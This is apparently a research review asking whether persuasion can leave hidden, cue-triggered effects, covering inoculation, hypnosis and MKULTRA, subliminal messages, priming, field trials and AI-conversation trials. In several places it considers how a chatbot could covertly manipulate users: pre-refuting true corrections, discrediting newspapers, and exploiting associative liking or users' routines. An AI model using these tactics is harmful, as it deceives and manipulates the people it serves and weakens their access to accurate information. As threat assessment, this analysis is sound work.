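Someone who wants the public to ignore accurate reporting would benefit from general distrust, and they wouldn't need to know which report will appear in order to create it. A persuader could also argue against a particular true correction in advance, because McGuire's procedure doesn't depend on the attack being wrong. He told his students afterwards that he had written the messages as propaganda, without regard for the evidence. One of the truisms he defended was that everyone should have a chest X-ray every year to catch tuberculosis, which doctors no longer recommend. His averages combine all four truisms, so they don't show how well the defence worked for that one.

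Banas and Miller came closer to a direct test in 2013, in an experiment with 312 people. They inoculated participants against a film alleging a conspiracy behind the attacks of 11 September 2001, but first warned some of them about the inoculation message. The warning made the inoculation less effective, which means it prepared people to resist a message meant to protect them from a false claim.

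In *Poison Parasite Counter*, Cialdini, Lasky-Fink and colleagues tested a counter-message designed to come back to mind whenever people see a rival's advertisement. They showed Americans an advertisement for an invented candidate, Walter McKinley, and later a response accusing him of deceiving voters. Some people saw the response laid over an exact copy of McKinley's advertisement, while the rest saw the same accusations in a different visual style. In an experiment with 713 people, both versions worked equally well when participants gave their opinion straight away. Other participants answered at the end of the 15-minute survey, after seeing McKinley's original advertisement again. Among them, willingness to vote for him was 0.63 standard deviations lower in those who had seen the copied design than in those who had seen the different one.

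This looks like a triggered response, with the rival's own advertisement as the cue. The accusations did not have to be true for it to work, since McKinley does not exist. But everyone saw the advertisement again before answering at the end, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the cue from the effect of time. Opinions of McKinley had also recovered in both groups by then. The copied design slowed that recovery, so the cue preserved an effect that was already visible at the start. Across seven experiments with 3,678 people, Cialdini and colleagues report lasting effects, including on real donations to political candidates.

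Discrediting a whole type of source in advance seems to be less effective. Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, had some people read a 174-word passage on why AI-written text can be biased or false before they read a misleading AI-written article in favour of trickle-down economics. In the first experiment, with 603 people in six groups, the passage reduced general trust in AI-generated information by about 0.4 standard deviations. It did not significantly reduce the article's influence on people's reasoning in this experiment or a second one. Debunking the article afterwards did reduce its influence, and combining the debunking with the advance passage eliminated it.

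In the experiments on AI labels, people also thought less of a text without being less persuaded by it. A chatbot that criticises newspapers throughout a conversation might therefore make someone say they distrust newspapers without making a particular report much less persuasive to them. The combined result is more worrying, because an attack on the source might add to the effect of a specific rebuttal. Spearing and colleagues criticised AI in general, and a specific accusation against a named journalist could work better, as such an accusation did when Ecker and colleagues revealed a researcher's conflict of interest after a false claim.

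AI can already help write inoculations. In a 2024 experiment, Linegar and colleagues used a language model to help write warnings about election rumours for 4,293 registered American voters. The warnings reduced belief in the rumours for at least a week. These warnings were accurate, but writing inaccurate ones would take no more skill. A chatbot could also get around some of the narrowness that McGuire found by asking what someone has heard, working out which corrections they are likely to meet, and refuting several of them in one conversation while adding arguments for the false belief.

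Resistance to correction is the most plausible of the conditional effects, partly because the persuader does not have to create a new desire or rely on an arbitrary signal. The person only has to keep a belief they already hold, and the correction itself is the cue. Many controlled experiments have found that inoculation produces resistance, and some of the effect can last a month. The evidence for harmful use is much more limited. It consists mainly of a few experiments on warnings and political advertisements, and the general point that inoculation works the same way whether or not the attack on the belief is true.

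These experiments allow a rough estimate of how strong a harmful version might be. McGuire's refutation prevented 89% of the damage from an attack that used the same arguments. If a false refutation worked as well and then faded at the rate of the climate text, a correction that would normally lower a false belief by 20 points would lower it by about 2 points on the same day, 11 points after eight days and 13 points after 29 days. These figures are probably too high for contested political subjects, where people have already heard both sides. If the correction used an argument the chatbot had not anticipated, and the chatbot had offered no supporting arguments, McGuire's results suggest that it would lower the belief by nearly the full 20 points.

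## Claims of hidden triggers: hypnosis, subliminal messages, priming and Cold War programmes

*The Manchurian Candidate*, a 1959 novel and 1962 film, illustrates the popular idea of a triggered response. Captors brainwash an American soldier so that seeing the queen of diamonds makes him obey any order, even to kill, and then forget what he did. The soldier has no wish to kill and does not know that he has a trigger, whereas if-then plans and inoculation work with goals and beliefs that people already have. People who think this kind of control is really possible usually point to hypnosis, secret Cold War research or messages too brief to notice.

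### Dangerous acts under hypnosis

Early experiments seemed to show that hypnosis could make people act against their judgement. In 1939, Rowland asked four deeply hypnotised people to pick up a rattlesnake from a box, and three tried, but invisible glass stopped them. Of 42 people who were not hypnotised, 41 were too frightened to go near the box. In 1952, Young reported that seven of eight hypnotised people handled snakes and threw acid.

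Orne and Evans (1965), in *Social control in the psychological experiment*, pointed out that Rowland and Young had pressed the hypnotised people much harder than the others. Orne and Evans repeated Young's procedure at the University of Sydney with better control groups. The experimenter asked students to pick up one of Australia's most venomous snakes, take a dissolving coin out of concentrated nitric acid with a bare hand, and throw the acid in an assistant's face. Glass again separated the students from the snake, and the experimenter secretly swapped the acid for a harmless liquid before they threw it.

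The most important control group consisted of people who did not respond to hypnosis. Orne and Evans told them to pretend to be hypnotised and try to fool the hypnotist. He did not know who was pretending, so he put the same pressure on everyone. Each group had six people.

| Group | What the experimenter's manner conveyed | Tried to pick up the snake | Tried to take the coin from the acid | Threw the "acid" |
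|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypnotised | You will do it | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Pretending to be hypnotised | You will do it | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Awake | You will do it | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Awake | You will probably refuse | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The sixth hypnotised student became upset at the sight of a harmless lizard and never reached the dangerous tasks. When the experimenter asked the other five again the next day, when they were awake and without the same expectation, only three would attempt any of the tasks. This difference would have looked like strong evidence for the power of hypnosis if the experiment had not included simulators.

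Almost everyone who complied said afterwards that they had felt safe because they believed responsible scientists would not let anyone get hurt. University colleagues, who were not in an experiment, refused even to take the coin out of the acid. The students' trust in the researchers therefore explains their behaviour better than hypnosis does. Each group had only six people, but even one simulator throwing "acid" shows that the act does not require hypnosis.

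Orne and Evans's experiment could not test whether hypnosis can make people do harm, because the students did not believe they were doing any. Orne and Evans did not claim to have ruled it out, and they doubted that any laboratory experiment could test it, since participants will always assume that someone has taken precautions.

### Post-hypnotic suggestions outside the laboratory

A post-hypnotic suggestion is an instruction given under hypnosis to be carried out afterwards. In 1968, Orne, Sheehan and Evans published an experiment that tested something fairly close to the popular idea of a trigger. They told hypnotised participants that they would touch their forehead whenever they heard the word "experiment". A receptionist then used the word as participants left the building and again when they returned the next day. Five of the 17 highly hypnotisable people responded, and none of the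 simulators, who had been asked to fake being hypnotised, did. With so few people, the true share could be anywhere from about 10% to 56%.

This result passes two of the four tests, because the response depended on the cue and the simulators served as a control group. It has not replicated well. *Behavioral persistence in carrying out a posthypnotic suggestion beyond the hypnotic context* (Damaser, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2010) describes a 1987 experiment by Spanos and others, who suspected that the receptionist had given participants unintended hints. When students who seemed unconnected to the study gave the cue instead, almost nobody responded, although many participants did respond to the hypnotist as much as a week later. Touching one's forehead is harmless, so neither experiment tested whether people would do something they objected to.

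Other experiments tested how long people would keep following a suggestion. In the 1960s, Damaser gave students 150 addressed postcards each and told them to mail one every day. Some received this instruction only under hypnosis, some as a plain request while awake, and some both ways. Over about ten weeks, students given only the hypnotic suggestion mailed an average of 20.5 cards, while those given the request, with or without the suggestion, mailed about 44.

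The study had only 29 participants, and the advantage of the plain request was statistically significant only among people of medium hypnotisability. The highly hypnotisable people who received only the suggestion kept sending postcards for between 4 and 60 days. Even the 60 days doesn't show that a suggestion can last that long unaided, because the pile of postcards at home was a daily reminder.

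The highly hypnotisable participants had also received a suggestion to forget the session, which left some of them confused. One thought she was supposed to mail cards for only a week. Another had received only the plain request, yet wondered whether the experimenter had told him under hypnosis not to mail any. Damaser and colleagues found no significant relationship between how much people had forgotten and how many cards they sent. Still, these interviews suggest that people who can't remember an instruction may guess wrongly what it was, which is a practical problem for anyone who wants to plant an instruction and hide it.

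*Posthypnotic Responding Away from the Hypnotic Setting* (Barnier and McConkey, 1998) used the same task with highly hypnotisable people over 16 weeks, and a plain request again produced more postcards than a suggestion. In the second experiment, hypnotised people sent more cards than simulators but only as many as people who had simply agreed to help when asked. The long-term figures are less reliable because some participants in the first experiment told friends and family, who reminded them about the task or talked them out of it.

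Hypnosis does seem to change how the action feels. People given the suggestion described a compulsion that took little effort, while people given the request said they were keeping a promise. In Spanos's experiment, too, highly hypnotisable people rated their responses as less voluntary than simulators did, even after the researchers had urged everyone to be honest. So post-hypnotic suggestion is real, but it works best on a minority of willing people, and the evidence gives no reason to think they comply with it more than they would with a request.

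### What the CIA attempted

The US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) took the idea of hidden control seriously well before the novel appeared. In 1950 its director approved Project BLUEBIRD, which was renamed Project ARTICHOKE the following year. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Project MKULTRA, the CIA's Program of Research in Behavioral Modification* (1977) lists the project's aims, which included protecting the agency's staff from hostile control and investigating whether special interrogation techniques could control a person. In a July 1952 memorandum, the CIA asked whether anyone could make a person submit to another's will and be unaware of it afterwards.

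ARTICHOKE teams interrogated people overseas using hypnosis together with sodium pentothal, a sedative reputed to be a truth drug. The National Security Archive (2026), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, notes that the teams staged the sessions as medical appointments to put people at ease.

MKULTRA, the best-known programme, ran from 1953 to 1964. Richard Helms, who proposed it and later became director of the CIA, hoped among other things for a drug that would help in "implanting suggestions and other forms of mental control". Eight of MKULTRA's 149 subprojects concerned hypnosis, including two that combined it with drugs. Another 56 concerned the effects of drugs or alcohol on behaviour, and at least six of these involved people who did not know they were being used. In one project, a man working for the agency met strangers in bars, invited them to an apartment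 and slipped LSD into their food or drink.

The research did serious harm. Frank Olson, a civilian Army scientist, fell to his death from a hotel window in 1953, about a week after CIA officers secretly gave him LSD. But there is little sign that the agency found what it was looking for. In 1977 its director, Stansfield Turner, agreed with a senator that the experiments had produced few useful results, and a colleague knew of no drug from the programme that had ever been used in operations.

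John Gittinger, a psychologist who had worked for the agency for 26 years, told the senators that by the early 1960s he no longer believed in brainwashing by drugs or other exotic means. *The Manchurian Candidate*, he said, had "made something impossible look plausible". He said captors got their results by isolating prisoners and interrogating them under stress for long periods. These methods require physical custody, which someone who can only send messages does not have.

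The CIA seems to have helped pay for research that weakened the case for hypnotic control. Orne and Evans acknowledge a grant from the Human Ecology Fund, and Gittinger testified that the fund's money came from the CIA and that recipients often didn't know this.

### Missing records and single cases

In January 1973, agency staff destroyed the MKULTRA files on the orders of Sidney Gottlieb, who had run the programme and was acting on instructions from Helms. Seven boxes survived because the budget section had stored them separately, but they contain mostly approvals and receipts and seldom show the results of the work. The National Security Archive (2024) has since helped to publish more than 1,200 records on the CIA's behavioural research, but the collection cannot include files that were destroyed or never created. In 1963 the agency's inspector general had found that officers made no records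 of how they planned and approved tests.

Turner's statement that little came of the research is weaker evidence than it sounds, because he relied on the same incomplete files. The programme's methods are a better reason to doubt that it secretly succeeded. According to the inspector general, the people running the covert drug tests were not qualified observers and seldom saw their subjects after the first few hours. They could hardly have noticed a response that appeared weeks later.

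Helms's letters also suggest that the agency had no reliable technique. In 1964 he asked permission to resume covert testing, complaining that without it the agency had only "the illusion of a capability". He was writing about drugs, but losing the tests would have mattered less if the agency had known how to control people by other means. The missing files could still have recorded an occasional success with an unusual person. They are less likely to have recorded a dependable method, since academic researchers have studied hypnosis openly for decades without finding one.

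Even an occasional success would be hard to interpret. In *The Search for the "Manchurian Candidate"* (1979), the journalist John Marks describes a 1954 CIA test in which an officer hypnotised a secretary and told her to shoot a sleeping colleague. She picked up a pistol, not knowing it was unloaded, and pulled the trigger. Afterwards she seemed to remember nothing. But nobody tested whether an unhypnotised secretary would do the same, and the hypnotised one may have assumed, like the students in Sydney, that the people in charge would not let her kill anyone.

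In criminal cases the harm is real, but there is still no comparison with what the person would have done without hypnosis, and a defendant has an obvious reason to blame a hypnotist. Orne (1962), in *Antisocial Behavior and Hypnosis*, reviewed experiments and criminal cases, found that they often contradicted each other, and concluded that the question was unresolved.

Small negative studies leave room for doubt as well. If a researcher tests a trigger on 20 people and none respond, it could still work on as many as 14% of people. Hypnosis research therefore cannot prove that nobody is susceptible to a hidden trigger, but it does show that the famous demonstrations have simpler explanations.

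### Subliminal messages

Subliminal messages are words, pictures or sounds that are too brief or too faint for people to notice consciously. Their reputation comes largely from an invented result. In 1957, the American market researcher James Vicary announced that he had flashed "Eat Popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" on the screen during films at a New Jersey cinema. He said popcorn sales had risen by about 58% and Coca-Cola sales by 18%. He never published his data, and in 1962 he admitted to the magazine *Advertising Age* that he had collected too little to draw any conclusion. By then the story had alarmed the public, and some lawmakers have since banned subliminal techniques.

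Greenwald, Spangenberg and colleagues ran a much better test in 1991, using commercial self-help tapes with hidden messages that supposedly improved either memory or self-esteem. For a month, 237 people who wanted these improvements listened to the tapes. Half of them unknowingly received tapes with the wrong label, so someone trying to improve their memory might be hearing messages about self-esteem. This separated the effect of the messages from the effect of expecting them to work.

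The hidden messages had no effect on memory or self-esteem. Scores on both rose somewhat for everyone, regardless of the tape. But the visible label influenced what participants believed about themselves, and more than a third thought they had improved in the way it promised.

Some laboratory experiments have found that subliminal messages can affect drinking. Strahan, Spencer and Zanna reported in 2002 that words about thirst, flashed too briefly to read, made people drink more if they were already thirsty. In 2006, Karremans, Stroebe and Claus repeatedly flashed the name of a brand of iced tea at Dutch students for about a fortieth of a second. Immediately afterwards, thirsty students were more likely to choose that brand over mineral water, but the message made little difference to students who weren't thirsty. These experiments were small and predate the routine use of preregistration,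 so the true effects may be smaller than reported.

The delays are also very short. Ruch, Züst and Henke (2016) showed people faces paired with occupations, again too briefly to see, and found a slight influence on judgements about the same faces about 20 minutes later, an unusually long delay for this kind of research. If subliminal persuasion works at all, it probably nudges people for a few minutes towards one of several options that would all satisfy something they already want.

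### Behavioural priming

In behavioural priming, people consciously see words or images but supposedly do not realise that these affect what they do. In the most famous example, Bargh, Chen and Burrows (1996) had 30 students rearrange jumbled words into sentences. For half of them, the words included some associated with old age, such as "Florida" and "wrinkle". These students then took about 8.3 seconds to walk down a corridor, compared with 7.3 seconds for the others. Repeating the experiment with another 30 students gave almost the same result.

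Doyen, Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2012 with 120 people and timed them with infrared sensors instead of a stopwatch. The words made no difference to walking speed. In another experiment, they led some experimenters to expect slow walking and others to expect fast walking. Participants who had seen the old-age words walked more slowly only when the experimenter expected them to. As with the snakes and acid in Sydney, the experimenter's expectations seem to have mattered more than the supposed trigger.

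One failed replication does not discredit a whole field, and large reviews disagree about behavioural priming:

| Review | What it pooled | Average effect (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Weingarten and colleagues (2016) | 133 studies using words | about 0.33 |
| Dai and colleagues (2023) | 351 studies of all kinds | 0.37 |
| Mac Giolla and colleagues (2024) | 18 close replications involving an original author | 0.40 |
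| Mac Giolla and colleagues (2024) | 52 close replications by independent teams | 0.00 |

Correcting for publication bias changed the averages in the first two reviews only a little. But such corrections can miss some of the bias, as with if-then plans, and they cannot remove an experimenter's influence on participants. The independent replications are more convincing because they avoid much of the selection of results, and none of the 52 found a significant effect in the original direction.

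Original authors might get better results because they know how to run the procedure properly, so the last two rows are not conclusive. But an effect that only its discoverers can produce would be of little use to a persuader. Weingarten and colleagues also found stronger effects when the words related to a goal that people valued, a limit that also appears in research on thirst and if-then plans. Any real priming effect is likely to be small, fade within the session and depend on what people already want. There is almost no evidence that priming can make people do something they don't care about, such as walking slowly.

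### Liking by association

Evaluative conditioning is a change in how much people like something after repeatedly seeing it next to things they already like or dislike. For example, an advertiser might show a new soft drink alongside happy friends. The evidence for this effect is much stronger than the evidence for behavioural priming. Hofmann, De Houwer and colleagues pooled over 200 studies in 2010 and found an average effect of d = 0.52, a medium-sized change in attitude.

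It would be closer to a hidden influence if it worked on people who had not noticed the pairings, and Olson and Fazio reported in 2001 that it did. They asked participants to watch a stream of images for particular targets, while cartoon characters occasionally appeared beside pleasant or unpleasant words and pictures. Participants later preferred the characters that had appeared with pleasant ones, even after the researchers excluded anyone who seemed to have noticed the pattern.

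Moran, Hughes and colleagues repeated this experiment in 2021 with 1,478 people in twelve laboratories, and fixed their analysis in advance. They found a small effect among people who hadn't noticed the pairings when they used Olson and Fazio's method of identifying them, but no effect when they used any of three other methods. The original method may have missed some people who had noticed, and those people could account for the small effect. Hofmann and colleagues had already found larger effects among people who were aware of the pairings.

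People can notice that two things are paired without realising that the pairing influences them. For example, someone may notice that a politician always appears next to cheerful children but not realise that this is why they like the politician. An AI that generates pictures or chooses examples could exploit this. But the new liking would be measurable on an attitude scale straight away, without a later cue.

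## Field experiments on plans, warnings and political campaigns

A field experiment tests an attempt to influence people in ordinary life, often when they don't know they are being studied. Researchers assign people at random, but they can't make anyone answer the phone, watch a video to the end or ignore what others say. Field experiments therefore give a better idea of how much influence a persuader could expect to have than laboratory experiments do.

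### Plans to vote

Nickerson and Rogers (2010), in *Do You Have a Voting Plan?*, tested if-then plans on 287,228 registered Democrats before Pennsylvania's 2008 presidential primary. They chose people who had voted in no more than one primary since 2000, and a commercial call centre phoned some of them in the last three days before the vote. The standard call reminded people of the election and of their duty to vote. A second version also asked whether they intended to vote. The planning version added three questions, about the time they expected to vote, the place they would set out from and their activities just before. The researchers used official records to check who voted.

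| Call | People | Reached by phone | Turnout | Effect on the whole group (pp) | Effect on those reached (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 228,995 | – | 42.9% | – | – |
| Standard reminder | 19,411 | 26.3% | 42.8% | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Reminder and question about intention | 19,411 | 25.8% | 43.4% | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Reminder, question and plan | 19,411 | 23.0% | 43.8% | 0.9 | 4.1 |

The last two columns differ because the callers reached only about a quarter of the people on their lists. A campaign that paid for the planning calls would have gained 0.9 points across its whole list. The estimated effect on people who took the call was 4.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.8 to 7.4. Some of that gain may come from the question about intention, and Nickerson and Rogers acknowledge that their sample, though large, was too small to separate its effect from that of planning.

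The planning call seemed to work only on people who were the sole eligible voter in their household. It raised turnout by 9.1 percentage points among those it reached, and had no detectable effect on people in households with more than one eligible voter. Nickerson and Rogers had not predicted this. They suggest that people who live with other voters talk about the election and have already worked out when to vote. People in one-voter households more often answered "don't know" to the planning questions, which fits that explanation.

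The same experiment casts doubt on an older result. In a small study of the 1984 election, asking people whether they intended to vote had apparently raised turnout by 23 percentage points. Other researchers had already failed to reproduce this with a sample almost ten times as large, and Nickerson and Rogers found a gain of only about 2 points among people reached, which could be due to chance. Their own planning result has also "gone largely unreplicated", according to *Implementation Intentions, Information, and Voter Turnout*, a report of a later voting experiment.

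There is a little evidence on longer delays. Goldstein, Imai and colleagues (2008), in *Nudging Turnout*, ran experiments during the 2005 German federal election and the 2006 US midterms. Asking people whether they intended to vote on election day raised turnout when the election was days away, but not when it was months away. If the question had created a lasting intention, it should have raised turnout in both cases.

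### Plans for vaccinations and exercise

In *Using Implementation Intentions Prompts to Enhance Influenza Vaccination Rates*, Milkman, Beshears and colleagues (2011) tested planning prompts that involved no conversation. An American utility company offered its staff free flu vaccinations at work, and 3,272 employees who were over 50 or had a chronic illness received a mailing with the times and places. Some mailings also had a blank space for employees to write down the date, or the date and time, they planned to be vaccinated.

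Of the 1,268 people whose mailing had no space to write in, 33.1% got vaccinated. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the rate was 4.2 percentage points higher (interval 0.5 to 7.8) among the 1,270 people invited to write a date and time. It was 1.5 points higher among the 734 people invited to write only a date, which is compatible with no effect.

This is the best field evidence that a message can change behavior later, when a cue occurs, because the first clinic was on average about two and a half weeks away. A line on a sheet of paper still changed what a few people did. But they had the paper, and someone who writes "Tuesday, 10 am" on it and pins it up has made a reminder as well as a plan. Nobody recorded who filled in the space or kept the mailing, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the plan from that of the reminder.

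The prompt raised vaccination by 7.9 percentage points at sites where the clinic was open for a single day and by 1.7 points at sites where it was open longer. Milkman and colleagues had not expected this difference, and it could be due to chance. A real difference would make sense, though, because someone who forgets a one-day clinic has no second chance to go.

Making a plan did not increase gym visits in a preregistered experiment with 877 members of a private gym in the American Midwest. Half ticked the days and hours when they would work out over the next two weeks and could have the plan sent as calendar invitations, while the other half ticked when they had worked out in the previous two weeks. Over the two weeks that followed, the planners averaged 2.3 visits and the others 2.6. After adjustment for earlier attendance, the results rule out a gain of more than about 2%.

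The planners were 21 percentage points more likely to turn up on a day they had planned than on a day they had not. It seems that they had mostly written down visits they were going to make anyway, though they planned seven visits on average, including many they never made. Without a control group, the 21-point difference would look like good evidence that the plans worked. A company would make the same mistake if it judged its assistant's suggested plans by how often users followed them.

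Attendance was 35% on the first day people had planned to visit and 27% on the third. This is only weak evidence that a plan becomes less effective with time or repetition, because people who planned many visits may differ from those who planned few.

### Inoculation on YouTube

The main field test of inoculation against misinformation used two short videos, one about emotional language and one about false dichotomies (arguments that present only two options when there are more). They ran as advertisements before other YouTube videos in the United States. The campaign reached about 5.4 million people, of whom 967,347 watched for at least 30 seconds. Within a day, some of these viewers saw a single question about which manipulation technique a made-up headline used. The researchers compared 11,432 answers from viewers with 11,200 from similar users who had not seen either video.

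Viewers answered correctly about 5% more often. The standardised difference averaged 0.09, slightly below the 0.10 that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest worthwhile effect. The video about false dichotomies had an effect of 0.13, whereas in a laboratory-style experiment it had improved paid participants' recognition of the technique by 0.68. The paid participants rated ten posts and the YouTube users answered one multiple-choice question, but a fivefold drop is too large to attribute confidently to that difference alone.

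Even the 0.09 may be too high. Most people skipped the advertisement, and the study compared those who chose to keep watching with a group that included people who would have skipped it. People patient enough to keep watching may also be better at answering questions. Every headline contained a manipulation technique, so the test could not show whether viewers had become more suspicious of honest headlines, which is the main dispute about inoculation games.

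The typical delay between video and question was 18 hours, so the campaign did not test whether the effect would last as long as in the laboratory, where a similar video still had some effect after a month. The campaign measured recognition, and YouTube gave the researchers no data on what people then watched or shared. Each view cost about five cents, so even a small effect could be worthwhile.

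### Political persuasion

Television advertising is the clearest case of rapid decay. For *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (2011), Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues worked with the 2006 re-election campaign of Texas governor Rick Perry. The campaign let them randomise when its advertisements started in 18 of the state's media markets and how often they appeared on television. Interviewers phoned samples of voters every day.

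According to *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials, the television advertisements improved Perry's standing by 4.73 percentage points in the weeks when they aired. In the week after, the effect was −0.17 points, which is practically zero. Radio advertisements had no significant effect. The television advertisement was mostly landscapes, schools and expressions of Texan pride, and gave viewers little to learn and remember.

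Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, had people read either nothing or one of five real newspaper opinion pieces arguing for libertarian policies, such as a flat tax. The corrected figures in the paper's *Errata* show that reading a piece immediately moved attitudes on its subject by an average of 0.52 standard deviations among 3,571 people recruited online, and by 0.28 among 2,181 journalists, congressional staff and other professionals. In the online group, about half of the effect remained after ten days, and it shrank little more by day 30.

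Coppock and colleagues suggest that an article brings certain considerations to mind, which wears off within days, and gives people information, which lasts. This would also explain why Perry's advertisements had no lasting effect. About half of the articles' effect lasted, which is similar to, or slightly higher than, the 36 to 42% that remained a month after the AI conversations in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*.

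However, this was a survey experiment, and Coppock and colleagues acknowledge that its results may be an upper bound. Outside a survey, people skip articles that look boring or disagreeable, and often read a reply on the same page. If half a million people read an article and a tenth of them change their minds, national opinion moves by only about 0.02 percentage points.

The most durable effect came from conversations on the doorstep. Broockman and Kalla (2016), in *Durably reducing transphobia*, studied a campaign in Miami in which canvassers spoke to voters for about ten minutes. The canvassers asked people to describe a time when others had judged them for being different, and to consider whether transgender people might feel the same. Voters in the comparison group talked with canvassers about recycling. Of the 501 people who came to the door, 385 answered a survey three months later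 that appeared unrelated to the visit.

The conversations made people feel about 10 points warmer towards transgender people on a scale from 0 to 100, and the canvassed group was still more accepting at every follow-up. At six weeks, Broockman and Kalla showed both groups a real attack advertisement against laws protecting transgender people. Support for such a law fell by about the same amount in both groups, so the canvassed group remained more supportive. The advertisement's effect had disappeared by three months.

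Fewer than 3% of the voters invited to take part in a series of online surveys agreed, and the participants all came from this group, so they may have been unusually willing to listen. Broockman and Kalla also did not test which part of the conversation made the effect last. They suspect it was the effort of thinking the matter through.

Most campaign contact has much smaller effects. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) pooled 40 earlier field experiments and added nine of their own, which increased the evidence on phone calls and canvassing about tenfold. Their best estimate of the average effect on whom people vote for in a general election is zero. Their estimate for television and online advertising is also zero, but rests on less evidence.

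Campaigns are more effective at persuading voters when there is no party label to guide them, as in primaries and votes on ballot measures. Campaigns have also sometimes won over voters in general elections by running early experiments to find persuadable groups, usually when the opposing candidate held unusually unpopular positions. An AI that could identify persuadable people during a conversation might do this more cheaply, but these experiments didn't test that.

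### Why the effects shrink

The next table compares the laboratory and field results. It converts percentages into standard deviations using the same bell-curve assumption as the earlier examples of if-then plans.

| Influence | Laboratory or survey effect (d) | Field effect (d) | Delay in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan to vote | 0.27 for behaviour, or 0.15 for all outcomes after correction for publication bias | 0.02 for the whole group, 0.10 for those reached | 1 to 3 days |
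| Plan to get a flu vaccination | As above | 0.11 | 1 to 6 weeks |
| Plan to exercise | As above | −0.09 (not significant) | About 2 weeks |
| Video about false dichotomies | 0.68 | 0.13 | About 18 hours |
| Newspaper articles | 0.52 for op-eds | No consistent effect | – |

The last row compares different articles, but Coppock and colleagues also describe a 2013 study that tested newspaper stories in both the laboratory and the field. The stories had large effects on some attitudes in the laboratory, but only one of 17 measures changed significantly in the field, about as many as chance alone would produce. People in the field may not have read the stories, so the field trial may have missed a modest effect.

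Publication bias and the low share of people reached could explain most of the shrinkage in the voting experiment. An effect size of 0.27 would raise turnout from 42.9% to about 54%, a gain of 11 points. Correcting for publication bias lowers the effect size to 0.15 and the gain to about 6 points. Because the callers reached only 23% of the people, the expected gain falls further, to 1.4 points. Nickerson and Rogers measured a gain of 0.9 points, and 1.4 is easily within the margin of error. The vaccination trial is also consistent with the corrected estimate, which predicts a 5.6-point rise in the vaccination rate, compared with the 4.2 points measured.

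So for one-off actions, laboratory and field results are roughly similar once the laboratory results are corrected, although the corrected figure also includes outcomes other than behaviour.

The gym members had received and completed their plans, so failed delivery does not explain that trial's result. Many probably had routines already, and a plan cannot add a visit that someone was going to make anyway. The same probably applies to voters who had discussed the election at home.

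Rival messages matter most in general elections. Kalla and Broockman argue that by election day voters have already heard whatever the campaign would tell them, and that most decide by party label, so one more leaflet adds nothing. An opponent's advertising can't simply have cancelled out the campaigns' messages in these experiments, because the opponent did not know who was in the control group and reached both groups equally. Experiments that introduce people to an unfamiliar issue and ask for their opinion a minute later lack these obstacles, so they make persuasion look easier than it is.

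Some people also never encounter the cue in their plan. A woman who plans to vote on her way home from work may have to stay late, or a man who plans to visit a clinic may be out on a repair job when it is open. None of the trials recorded how often this happened, so we don't know how much of the shrinkage it caused.

An AI assistant would avoid some of these losses because it is already talking to its users and could fit a cue to their routines. It would still face rival messages and existing habits. Eight weeks of stealth persuasion by a chatbot moved support for a policy by only about 1 point, so better delivery does not guarantee a large effect.

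### Whether any effect grew

The Miami canvassing experiment contains the only result that looks like a dormant attitude. Three days and three weeks after the conversations, the canvassed group and the comparison group gave equal support to a law protecting transgender people from discrimination. The canvassed group's support was higher by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale at six weeks, and by 0.30 points at three months.

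The reason is that the question had changed. Broockman and Kalla suspected that many people did not know what "transgender" meant, so from the sixth week the survey defined it. They had recorded this suspicion before collecting the answers. Support was then lower among people who had talked about recycling than among those who had been canvassed, who had already heard the definition at the door. The definition acted as a sort of cue, but the change in attitude was measurable without it, since general acceptance of transgender people had been higher in the canvassed group from the first survey onwards.

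When campaigns contacted voters many months before a general election, they often persuaded some of them at first, but the effect had disappeared by election day. Kalla and Broockman found the same pattern within four of the studies they analysed, which varied the timing of both the contact and the measurement. If campaign messages commonly had dormant effects that seeing the ballot could trigger, early contact should have had a larger effect on election day than it did at first.

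The voting, vaccination and YouTube experiments measured each outcome only once, so they could not have detected an effect that grew over time. None of the persuasion trials gave people an initial reason to reject a message and then checked whether that reason lost its influence, so they did not test the sleeper effect under the conditions that seemed to produce it in the laboratory.

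## Trials of AI conversations that measured people again later

A few research teams have randomly assigned people to different AI conversations and measured their views straight afterwards and again up to ten months later. These trials provide the most direct evidence on dormant effects because they show whether the influence of an actual AI conversation faded, lasted or grew.

### Conspiracy beliefs after two months

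In the first large trial of this kind, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory with 60% of them for three rounds, responding to their evidence. The rest talked with the same model about something unrelated, such as whether they preferred dogs or cats. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI, and the conversations lasted about eight minutes.

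On a 100-point scale, belief in the theory fell by 16.8 points more among people who had discussed it than in the control group. More than a quarter of the people who had discussed it finished below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group. Costello and colleagues asked again ten days and two months later, and the average had changed by less than a point each time. About 14% of participants did not complete the follow-up, but even if all of them had returned to their original beliefs, the effect would still have been 12.7 points.

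Close to 100% of the effect remained at the two-month follow-up, which is rare in persuasion research, but the effect did not measurably grow. The confidence interval for the change since the conversation runs from −2.2 to 2.3 points, which is consistent with a delayed gain of at most 2.3 points.

The conversation also reduced belief in conspiracy theories it had not covered. Participants rated 15 other well-known theories, and belief in the ones they had previously accepted fell by 9.4 points after the conversation, compared with 3.3 points in the control group. The gap was about 6 points at first and 5.3 points two months later. This is somewhat like a conditional effect, because it would matter only when one of those other theories came up, but it too was measurable on the first day.

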